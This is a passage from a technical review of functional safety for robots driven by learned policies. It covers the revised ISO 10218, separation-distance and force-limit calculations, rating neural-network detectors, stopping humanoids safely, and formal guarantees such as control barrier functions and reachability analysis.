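The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot", which vendors used for arms meant to work beside people without a fence, with *collaborative application*. An application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot, because an arm that is harmless while holding a pillow may be dangerous while holding a steel crate. This complicates the use of vision-language-action models, which are marketed on their ability to take on a new task from a new instruction. If the parcel robot's risk assessment covers "put the boxes on the belt", it doesn't cover "cut the straps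 first", even if the policy can do both.

Cybersecurity requirements are also new. Manufacturers and installers must assess the threats and, if an attack could endanger people, add protections such as user authentication and encrypted communication. Software safety settings now need checksums that reveal any change. An intruder could defeat a safety function by raising the arm's speed limit, and the PFHD would not reflect this danger because no component has failed.

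The second part of the standard absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. Installers had long treated it as the de facto standard, but much of it is now binding. Its two main methods are keeping the robot away from people and making contact harmless. Hartmann and colleagues list no new requirement on machine learning.

### Keeping a protective distance

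In *speed-and-separation monitoring*, sensors track where people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The distance at which it must react is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and *v*ᵣ is the arm's speed towards the person. The sensors and controls take *t*ᵣ to react, and the arm then travels a distance *d* in the time *t*ₛ it takes to stop. *C* allows for body parts that get past the sensor undetected, and *Z* for errors in measuring positions.

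Suppose that the parcel robot's base is parked and its arm moves at 1 metre per second. The controls react in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.4. Unless the system measures people's actual speed, the designer assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The other values are illustrative:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 | 0.80 |
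| Arm moves before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Arm moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Outstretched hand that a leg-height scanner misses | allowance | 1.10 |
| Measurement errors | allowance | 0.12 |
| Total | | 2.32 |

Slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed, with a braking time of 0.1 seconds, reduces the distance only to 1.58 metres, because most of it allows for the person walking and reaching. Slowing still lets the robot keep working as someone approaches. It can run at full speed while everyone is more than 2.3 metres away, slow down when somebody comes closer, and stop only at 1.6 metres.

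Designers have to use worst-case times. In Ding and colleagues' test cell, the stop command travelled by radio and normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, but the receiver could wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treated the link as lost. If the parcel robot used the same link, allowing for the extra 0.15 seconds or so would add another 0.4 metres.

This method suits learned policies because the formula does not depend on how the policy chooses its movements. If one rated function limits the arm's speed and another stops the arm within the stated time, the distance is valid for any movement the policy commands.

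### Making contact harmless

In *power-and-force limiting*, the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot traps part of the body against something. In *transient* contact, the robot bumps into somebody who can recoil. An annex gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on the thresholds at which people begin to feel pain.

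The force limits imply a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them, which gives a maximum speed of

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ

*F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body region, and *m*ₕ is the body region's mass. The robot's mass, *m*ᵣ, is counted as the load plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and a transient force limit of 280 newtons, twice the limit for clamping. If the parcel robot's arm has 60 kg of moving parts (again illustrative) and carries a 20 kg box, *m*ᵣ is 50 kg and *μ* is 22 kg. The arm may then move at no more than 0.38 metres per second, well under half the speed assumed above.

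Even that may be too fast, because the corner of a box concentrates the force on a small area and can exceed the pressure limit first. Installers now have to measure forces and pressures in contact tests, which Hartmann and colleagues expect to raise the cost of even simple installations. They conclude that speed-and-separation monitoring or an ordinary fence will often be better for fast applications. That seems right for heavy parcels and a target of 500 an hour.

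### Can a neural network have a Performance Level?

A laser scanner measures distances but doesn't recognise what it sees, so the parcel robot stops for a rolling box as readily as for a worker. A camera with a neural network trained to recognise people could avoid many of these stops. But if the robot relied on the network to stop for people, the network would be part of a safety function and would need PL d. A common argument holds that this is impossible:

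1. A PFHD describes the random wear of hardware, but a neural network doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic.
2. Whether the network fails depends on what the camera sees, so it has no fixed failure rate per hour.
3. A rating requires diagnostic coverage, and for a network's mistakes this is undefined.
4. Therefore a neural network can have neither a PFHD nor a Performance Level.

A network's failures are indeed systematic. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing, procedures or the like can remove. A network that misses a worker in a certain image will miss the same worker whenever it processes that image, even on a new computer. But ordinary software also fails only systematically, and Siemens's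 emergency stop reaches PL e with a controller that runs software. That software needs no failure rate of its own because its developers follow the rules for safety software.

Those rules presuppose a specification. A reviewer can check a program line by line against the requirement "cut the power if either input goes low", but nobody can specify what a person looks like that precisely. The German occupational safety body KAN also wrote in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, contained no usable information on AI.

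Light curtains, like neural networks, detect some objects more reliably than others. A light curtain is a row of light beams that trips when something blocks one, so it may miss a thin rod but will detect a leg. Engineers therefore state the smallest object the curtain is sure to detect, which works because a large enough opaque object always blocks a beam. Neural networks have no such simple worst case. A network might recognise a crouching worker 10 metres away but miss a standing worker 2 metres away who wears grey in front of grey boxes.

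One can still calculate a rate for stated conditions. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, keeping dangerous misses below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, means missing fewer than one approach in ten million. This rate isn't a PFHD, which measures the rate of dangerous equipment failures whether or not anybody is nearby. It would also stop being valid if the warehouse changed its uniforms, and confirming it by trials alone would take an impractical number of hours.

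"Undefined" is also too strong a word for diagnostic coverage. The computer that runs the network can check its own memory and processor like any other safety computer. To catch the network's mistakes, developers can add a radar and measure what share of the network's misses it detects in a test. That share may differ outside the test, however, and detectors tend to miss the same cases. If two networks each miss one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person once in a million approaches. If a tenth of their misses coincide, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 approaches. Two networks trained on similar images may well have trouble with the same grey uniform, while a radar should have different weaknesses.

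A rating may still be possible, but the accepted route to a PL relies on a specification that a learned person detector lacks, and test data can't simply replace that specification. Ding and colleagues take a similar position on their humanoid. Nobody has established a PFHD or diagnostic coverage for its learned balancing, and although a learned monitor could reduce the risk, the monitor's data alone would not justify a certifiable figure.

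The certificate of an "AI safety" product may cover only its computing hardware and conventional safety programs, which already reach the top ratings. The controller in Siemens's example supports PL e and SIL 3. That rating would not extend to a person detector running on the same hardware, because the detector's network can miss someone even when the hardware executes it correctly. Conversely, Ding and colleagues' humanoid received stop commands through standard industrial control software, but they could not claim a PL for it because it ran on an ordinary computer.

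### Three uses of AI around a safety function

TR 5469 distinguishes three ways to use AI, and the question of a rating is hardest for only one of them. AI can work inside a safety function, as the learned person detector would. A conventional safety function can guard a machine that AI controls, as when a laser scanner stops an arm that a learned policy moves. Or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function, for example to write the controller's program. ISO/IEC divides these uses into levels, here with examples for the parcel robot:

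| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Person detector that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions | Network that looks for signs of a failing scanner |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make decisions | AI tool that writes the stopping program |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that can't | AI tool that writes a diagnostic display |
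| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it | Policy whose movements make the scanner trip more or less often |
| D | Outside and adequately separated | Label reader on its own computer |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II is technology for which those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give it the properties it needs. Class III is technology for which engineers can't identify such methods. A small network with few inputs might fall into Class I or II, while a large model whose behaviour nobody can explain is more likely to be in Class III. Where the existing standards aren't enough, ISO/IEC suggests dividing the creation and use of the AI system into three stages and setting acceptance criteria for each.

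Most learned policies on industrial robots should fall under level C or D, with a conventional function as the guard. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi to let industrial robots use AI-based controllers safely. But a guard protects only against dangers it can detect. The parcel robot's scanner will stop the arm when a worker approaches, but it won't detect that the policy has stacked parcels badly and they will fall on somebody an hour later.

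Level C matters because a policy outside the safety function can still change that function's failure rate. If a better policy keeps the arm away from walkways and cuts protective stops from 25 an hour to 5, the contactors' mean time to dangerous failure rises from 100 years to 500. A policy that keeps swinging the arm towards people has the opposite effect. Retraining the policy could therefore invalidate the PFHD calculation even if the safety controls are unchanged.

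Level C also includes AI that adds protection the safety calculation doesn't rely on. The parcel robot could use its learned person detector to slow down early while still relying on the scanner for the stop. Similarly, Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid an obstacle stop based on laser measurements but left it out of the safety calculation. Such extra protection is probably the best current use of a learned detector near people, provided nobody later removes the scanner because the detector has worked well.

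### From a description to requirements

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC are turning it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. The first part will set requirements for all three uses of AI, including their processes, methods and architectures, according to its German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Manufacturers will have to apply it together with the existing functional safety standards. The parcel robot would still need a PFHD for its scanner and contactors, and a learned detector would have to meet additional requirements for how its developers built and tested it. An independent assessor could then check the detector against agreed requirements.

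The ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was unfinished when its third part, which contains worked examples, went out as a committee draft, a stage at which national bodies still comment on the content. The comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC listing. In announcing a talk on the series, exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, described the path as longer than expected and asked whether the proposed methods are adequate or the crucial ones are still to be found.

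Delaying the use of AI can also put people at risk. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor imagined having to defend a decision not to use AI that would have prevented an accident. That is already a reasonable worry when a learned detector would add to the scanner's protection. If the detector would replace the scanner, the manufacturer would first have to show that it misses fewer people than the scanner does.

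## Safe stopping, and robots that fall when power is cut

Siemens's emergency stop reaches PL e because two contactors cut the power. Cutting the power protects people only if the machine is harmless without it. The *safe state* is the condition a machine must reach when something goes wrong. For most industrial robots, that means standing still without power. A two-legged robot can't do this because it falls over when its motors lose power.

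### Three ways to stop

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises in a manual for its robot arms. Applied to the parcel robot's arm, they work like this:

| Category | What happens | On the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Brakes clamp the arm wherever it is |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | The arm slows down, then the brakes clamp it |
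| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | The arm slows down and its motors hold it in place |

Category 0 is the most robust because almost nothing has to work for the robot to stop. Springs close the brakes of a typical robot arm and electric current holds them open, so a broken cable or a failed controller also stops the arm. The arm stays still without any energy or computation. Ding and colleagues call such machines *fail-passive*, and the standards for safety controls assume that machines are fail-passive.

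A category 2 stop requires the controller and motors to keep working, so *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for shutdowns when there is danger. That is right for emergency stops but too broad for other protective stops. An arm can wait under power in a monitored standstill because the safety function can cut the power if the arm moves.

A walking humanoid has no such fallback. The average model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). If it collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases as much energy as a 20 kg parcel falling 2.3 metres, and it may trap anyone underneath.

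Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's humanoid, Digit, that fell when communication with its external safety controller failed. The company then put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop. It rates the controller's safety functions at PL d, but it kept its deployed robots behind barriers. The Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers and stops or sits down when people are near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting makes sense if the seated robot can lose power without toppling, but the robot still has to keep its balance while sitting down.

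### The Siemens humanoid cell

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues described an attempt to apply machinery safety methods as fully as possible to a humanoid robot. A Unitree G1 picked up and put down a one-inch cube in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If somebody interrupted the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio to the robot, whose walking policy had to bring it to a balanced standstill. The robot could move again only after a person reset the system.

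The team gave a time for each link in this chain, taken from data sheets, configured settings and measurements:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 (limit 192) |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

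With the normal radio delay, the slowest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's own stop accounts for nearly 90% of that. If the radio delay reaches the link's limit, the worst case is 1.27 seconds.

The team also tested communication failures by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection, and stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials and never fell. With only twelve trials, however, the true fall rate for such stops could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Ding and colleagues say the times match their budget, but the radio limit and the slowest stop add up to 1.2 seconds, slightly less than the longest trial took.

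The team's test plan had eight scenarios with 20 to 30 trials each, including people entering while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down. Only the communication loss scenario has published results. A later study is meant to cover the stopping distance at different speeds, the rate of false alarms and the robot's availability.

Ding and colleagues claim no Performance Level for the whole chain. Siemens's emergency stop ends in contactors with a known PFHD, but the humanoid cell replaces them with a proprietary walking policy that has no known PFHD. It's also unclear which stop category applies. They tentatively compare the stop to category 1, but it fits category 2 better because the robot needs power to stay upright, and category 2 isn't allowed for an emergency stop.

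The paper describes the external chain as capable of PL e, but its parts list includes a SICK light curtain that the manufacturer rates at PL c. The function that stops the robot when somebody enters therefore couldn't reach PL e even if the robot's own stop were perfect.

### How far away must people be?

ISO 13855, the type-B standard on positioning safeguards, determines how far the curtain must be from the danger. Ding and colleagues use the formula from its older edition:

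*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

This is the speed-and-separation formula without the terms for the robot's own movement and measurement errors. *K* is the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, *T* is the time from detection to standstill, and *C* again allows for a hand that gets past the sensor. In millimetres, *C* is 8 × (*d* − 14), where *d* is the thickness of the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, this curtain comes in 14 mm and 30 mm versions, so *C* is either 0 or 128 mm.

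Ding and colleagues give no value for *S*, but their figures are enough to calculate it. With 1.12 seconds and the finer curtain, *S* is 1.8 metres, and with 1.27 seconds and the coarser one it is 2.2 metres. The workspace measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. A curtain along its edge would leave the robot little or no room to work, so the curtain has to stand well in front of it. By comparison, a person walks only 0.8 metres before the parcel robot's arm stops.

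These distances assume that the danger stays where it is, but a humanoid may be walking towards the curtain. The 2024 edition of the standard covers this case with an extra term, which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out. The new formula is *S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *M* + *Z*, where *D* replaces *C*, *Z* covers matters such as measurement errors, and *M* is the distance the machine itself moves:

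*M* = *v*₀*T* − ½*bt*ₘ² + ½*at*ₛ²

Here *v*₀ is the machine's initial speed, *b* its deceleration over the braking time *t*ₘ, and *a* any acceleration during the control system's response time *t*ₛ. Suppose the G1 walks towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second (an illustrative speed), doesn't accelerate, and brakes evenly for one second. *M* is then 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 metres, and the total distance rises to about 2.6 metres before any allowance for measurement errors. If the safety engineer measures *T*, the standard requires them to use the highest of ten measurements.

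The formula doesn't allow for a fall, because ISO (2024) excludes "gravity falls" from the standard. A humanoid that topples as it comes to a stop can hit someone more than a metre and a half away, so the designer has to add that distance separately or put up a barrier.

### Why a harder stop can be less safe

Braking harder makes most machines safer because it shortens *T*. With a humanoid, it can cause a fall. In a simple model of walking, the robot is a weight carried at constant height *h* on light legs. If it moves at speed *v*, it can come to rest only if it puts a foot at a distance of

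*x* = *v*√(*h*/*g*)

in front of its centre of mass, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Engineers call this spot the *capture point*. At 0.5 metres per second, with the centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor, it is 13 cm ahead.

If the command arrives when both feet are on the floor and one of them reaches that far forward, the robot can stop where it is. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first, because freezing its joints would leave the body moving forward with no foot in the right place, and it would tip over. Ding and colleagues conclude that engineers should base the separation distance on the slowest stop, which begins with a foot in the air. They don't break down their range of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds by phase of the step, so a follow-up study would have to time the commands to arrive at different phases.

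### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Because the outcome of a stop depends on the robot's state, it would help to know at each moment whether the robot could stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this for a G1 that carried objects away from a conveyor cart. They define the *stoppability* of a state as the probability that a fixed stopping program, started from that state, brings the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit and without a fall or collision. A state counts as stoppable if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

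Testing thousands of stops on a real robot would wreck it, so the team recorded the robot's movements, recreated individual moments in simulation, started the stopping program from each, and labelled the result safe or unsafe. They then collected extra examples where the network made the most mistakes. Trained on about 7,300 examples chosen this way, the network recognised 88% of unsafe states, compared with 78% when trained on a similar number spread evenly over time.

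Catching more unsafe states means raising more false alarms. At one setting, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but accepted only 62% of safe ones. At another, it classified about 94% of each correctly. In five new runs on the real robot, it caught 94.1% of unsafe states and accepted 70.0% of safe ones.

When a stop fails, it is usually because the arms hit something while the legs stand still, not because the robot loses its balance. The stopping program moves the arms to a standard position without using any information about the surroundings. More than a quarter of evenly sampled moments were unsafe, mostly while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. The team plans to trigger a stop whenever the estimate drops below the threshold, but by then a stop is already likely to fail, and a robot that avoided all such states could hardly do its job. A better stopping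 program would probably help more than a better monitor, and Sun and colleagues suggest first steering the robot back to a state where it can stop safely.

They also argue that catching over 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the counterpart of PL d, but this doesn't follow. The 99% probably comes from a separate scale for equipment that has to act less than once a year, on which SIL 2 allows at most one failure per hundred demands. Machinery standards use an hourly limit, and SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If the G1 enters ten unsafe states an hour (an illustrative figure) and the monitor misses 0.6% of them, it misses one about every 17 hours. Not every miss leads to an accident, but the gap is still very large.

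Even a lower miss rate wouldn't be a PFHD because, as with a learned person detector, it would hold only for the conditions tested. When the team raised the floor friction in simulation, the monitor caught 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%, because the feet no longer slipped slightly during hard braking and the robot tripped in new ways. A new floor covering could therefore change the miss rate. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the more cautious Siemens study, which doesn't claim a certifiable figure for such a monitor.

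### The missing standard

No published ISO standard deals with balancing robots in industry. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, which lists a proposal to fill this gap, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial settings.

The proposal has become a draft, ISO 25785-1. The draft covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out robots that people ride, wear or steer by remote control, as well as the hazards of extreme climates and of loads such as molten metal and acid. Like ISO 10218, the standard will have a separate second part on installing the robot for a particular application,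 so the first part won't specify, for example, where to put a light curtain.

ISO lists the draft at the committee stage, before the wider round of comments and voting. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is due around mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that European standards bodies plan to adopt it too.

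China may set separate standards for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including electrical and mechanical safety, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). These are plans to write standards, so they don't yet specify how a robot should stop.

Prather and Keller wrote their report for a study group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. They describe stability as the critical bottleneck, because most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without actively balancing. They say the field lacks a shared classification of humanoids, ways to measure and validate stability, and guidance on how the robots should interact with people. They propose that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds.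 This division makes sense only if the three coordinate, since a limit on falls is of little use without an agreed test for them.

### Heavy loads and escape routes

Cutting the power can also be dangerous on a robot that doesn't balance. The parcel robot holds boxes by suction. If a category 0 stop also switches off the vacuum pump, the arm stays still, but a 20 kg parcel may drop on the person the stop was meant to protect. The designer has to treat the arm and the gripper separately, for example with a valve that traps the vacuum when the pump stops. Air still leaks in, so someone has to measure how long the heaviest and most porous parcels stay attached. If the arm has pinned a worker against the trailer wall, keeping it still is no longer safe, and rescuers need a way to release the brakes without dropping the load.

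A stopped robot can also block an escape route. If a robot with a base 1.2 metres wide loses power in the middle of a 2-metre aisle during a fire (again, illustrative figures), it can't run anybody over, but it leaves only 40 cm on each side. Driving it out of the way might clear the aisle, but people may be running, and ISO bases its separation distances on walking. It would be better to make the robot always keep to one side in the aisle, so that it leaves a single 80 cm gap wherever it stops. If that's too narrow for an escape route, the robot shouldn't use the aisle.

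The safe state for the parcel robot depends on what it is holding and where it is. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends testing this by withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and checking its response against an approved plan. Many random stops will occur with an empty gripper in an open area, so the warehouse should also deliberately test the worst moments, such as when the heaviest bag is at full height or the base is at the narrowest point of the aisle.

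## What mathematical proofs can guarantee

Stopping a robot at chosen moments tests only those moments. A mathematical proof can cover every moment, including those nobody thought to test, but only in a model of the robot and its surroundings. A formal guarantee therefore has the form "if the model holds, no run leaves the safe set". The *safe set* contains the states (positions, speeds and whatever else the model tracks) that the engineer accepts as safe. The set is *forward invariant* if a robot that starts inside it can never leave.

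### A worked example

Suppose the parcel robot's arm moves at speed *v* towards a person who approaches at speed *u*. The gap between them is *d*, and the arm can brake at rate *a*. Let

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) − *uv*/*a*

The second term is the distance the arm travels while braking. The third is the distance the person walks in the *v*/*a* seconds the arm needs to stop. So *h* is the gap that remains when the arm has stopped, and the safe set contains all states in which *h* is at least 0.

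Full braking keeps *h* constant. The gap *d* shrinks at the rate *v* + *u*. As *v* falls at the rate *a*, the braking distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the person's walking distance at the rate *u*, so the changes cancel:

d*h*/d*t* = −(*v* + *u*) + *v* + *u* = 0

An arm that brakes fully whenever *h* reaches 0 therefore comes to rest before the person reaches it. The guarantee doesn't cover contact after the arm stops, because the person can still walk into it.

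With illustrative values of *d* = 0.50 m, *v* = 1 m/s, *u* = 1.6 m/s and *a* = 5 m/s², *h* is 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.32 = 0.08 m. If the sensor reads 0.50 m but the person is 0.35 m away, the true value of *h* is −0.07 m. Even if the arm immediately brakes as hard as it can, the arm and the person collide after 0.16 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.2 m/s. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed that the person was 0.50 m away.

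### Control barrier functions

The function *h* in this example is a *control barrier function*. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the robot always has some command that keeps *h* from going negative. A *safety filter* uses such a function to check each commanded movement and change it if necessary. The policy can remain a black box because the filter checks only the policy's commands.

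An obvious rule would be that *h* must never fall, but then the arm could never approach anything. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proved that a looser rule is enough. In its simplest form, the rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Closer to the edge, it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

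In the example, with *γ* = 10 per second, *h* may fall by at most 0.8 m/s. If the arm kept its speed, *h* would fall by 2.6 m/s, so the filter makes it brake at at least 3.5 m/s². If the policy already commands harder braking, the filter does not change the command. The arm could keep its speed only if the person were at least 0.68 m away.

A real arm can also swerve, so the filter has many safe commands to choose from. It picks the one closest to the policy's command *c*:

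minimise ‖*c*′ − *c*‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh* under the command *c*′

This is a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve within milliseconds. Each pair of robot part and obstacle adds one constraint. Ames and colleagues demonstrated the idea on simulated cruise control, where the car always keeps a safe distance from the car in front, even if it has to drive below its desired speed.

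Somebody also has to construct *h* for a cluttered trailer. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) wraps one ellipsoid around the hazard and five around the gripper, wrist and forearm, then measures how far apart they are. The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation, which also describes electric potentials, for a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. Its filter checks hundreds of points on the arm and on whatever it is holding. The map needs an extra buffer as wide as the spacing between the points, so that nothing can slip between them.

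### Reachability analysis

A barrier function requires a formula that someone has shown to work. *Reachability analysis* instead calculates every state the robot could reach and checks whether any are unsafe.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings, and finds every state from which the robot can avoid harm even in the worst case. In the example, if the arm can brake but not retreat, these are exactly the states where *h* is at least 0. The method doesn't require anyone to guess a formula, but it usually requires a grid over all states. With 100 grid points per variable, the example's two variables need 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables (an angle and a speed for each joint) and would need 10²⁸. *NeHMO* (2026) therefore uses a neural network to learn the solution for several arms. This avoids the grid, but leaves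 open whether the network has learned the solution correctly.

Trajectory-based methods avoid the problem by analysing only a limited family of movements. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, call their version Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD). It works as follows:

1. Before the robot runs, engineers choose a family of short manoeuvres described by a few numbers, such as speed and turning rate. Each ends with braking to a stop.
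2. A computer calculates the area the robot could cover during each manoeuvre, including the error with which it follows its planned path.
3. While the robot runs, the software rules out every manoeuvre whose area touches an obstacle and chooses the best of the rest.
4. If it finds none in time, the robot finishes its previous manoeuvre and stops.

Because of the fourth step, the robot always has a checked way to stop. Kousik and colleagues ran the method on a small Segway at up to 1.25 m/s and a car-like rover at 1.5 m/s, with a new plan at least every half second. Neither robot collided with anything in dozens of demonstrations. Their proof covers only obstacles that stand still, so it would not cover the people in the parcel robot's warehouse.

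ARMOUR, described in *Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023), applies the idea to robot arms when the masses of the arm and its load aren't known exactly. It uses the equations of motion to calculate the space the arm may sweep and the motor torques it may need across the whole range of possible masses. In 100 simulated scenes with 13 to 40 boxes, and with the mass of each link uncertain by 3%, ARMOUR reached the goal 92 times, stopped safely 8 times and never crashed. A conventional planner given the true masses reached the goal 87 times and crashed 13 times.

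The program that suggests where to go affects how useful ARMOUR is, but not how safe it is. In seven harder scenes, such as reaching through a small window, the arm stopped safely without finishing every time when the suggestions followed a straight line. With a better route planner, it completed six of the seven. A VLA could replace the route planner, and if its suggestions were poor, the arm would handle fewer parcels but the suggestions would not cause collisions.

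### Bounds on a neural network's output

A proof can also be about the network itself. *Neural network verification* calculates which outputs a network can produce for a given range of inputs. The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval and computes these intervals one layer at a time.

Suppose a tiny neural network sets a robot arm's speed from a sensor reading *x* between 0 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* − 0.5 and another outputs 0.5 − *x*, but each outputs 0 when its result would be negative. The speed, in metres per second, is the sum of the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the speed can't exceed 1 m/s. This bound is correct but loose. The two outputs are never positive together, so the true maximum is 0.5 m/s. Analysing readings below and above 0.5 separately gives this exact maximum.

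Splitting quickly produces too many cases to check. A network with 300 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a VLA is vastly larger. Specifying the inputs is a more basic problem. One can define the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, but not the set of all images that show a worker.

A safety filter makes such bounds unnecessary for a VLA's movements because it checks every command. Verification matters more when a network is part of the safety argument, as with a *learned barrier function*. Wan and colleagues point out that a widely cited method of this kind has a valid theorem for the exact function, but its experiments use an unverified neural approximation. Later work extends the theorem to approximations with a known error, but applying it still requires establishing that error. The thesis *Reachable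 Sets for Control and Planning* describes the same trade-off. It constructs barrier functions by formal optimisation, which gives guarantees under uncertain parameters, but uses adversarial training for systems with too many variables.

### Requirements as formulas

A safe set describes where the robot may be, but many requirements also concern when things happen. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) expresses such requirements as formulas that a computer can check, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example:

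always (*d* ≥ 0.30 m) and eventually within 10 s (*e* ≤ 0.05 m)

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest person and *e* is the distance between the parcel and its target on the belt. The *satisfaction margin* measures by how much a run meets the formula. For "always", it is the lowest value during the run, and for "eventually", it is the highest. For "and", it is the smaller of the two conditions' margins.

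If nobody comes closer than 0.42 m and the parcel ends up 0.02 m from its target in time, the margins are 0.12 m and 0.03 m, so the run scores 0.03 m, the smaller of the two. If somebody comes as close as 0.25 m, the run scores −0.05 m however well the robot places the parcel. The combined score doesn't show which requirement had the smaller margin, so safety and performance should have separate formulas. If the formula also limits grip force, the computer has to compare metres with newtons, and the result depends on how the engineer scales them.

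A positive margin shows that one run met the requirement. Proving that every run will meet it requires calculating the lowest margin over all states the robot can reach. The margin is also useful without a proof. Wan and colleagues describe systems that calculate it for recorded, simulated or predicted runs, some of which use conformal prediction to allow for forecast errors. They also note that one set of temporal safety checks reads object positions directly from the simulator, and a real warehouse doesn't provide those positions.

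### From the proof to the warehouse

The argument that a proof makes the warehouse safe has five premises:

1. The robot responds to commands as the model describes.
2. The sensors locate people and objects to within a known error.
3. People move no faster than the model assumes.
4. The robot can always brake when the filter requires it.
5. Staying in the safe set prevents the harm in question.
6. Therefore, the robot doesn't cause that harm.

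The worked example shows how little it takes to break some of them. Each of these changes alone uses up the whole margin of 0.08 m:

| Quantity | Assumed | Margin gone at |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rate | 5 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| Delay before braking | none | 0.03 s |
| Error in measured distance | none | 0.08 m |
| Person's speed | 1.6 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

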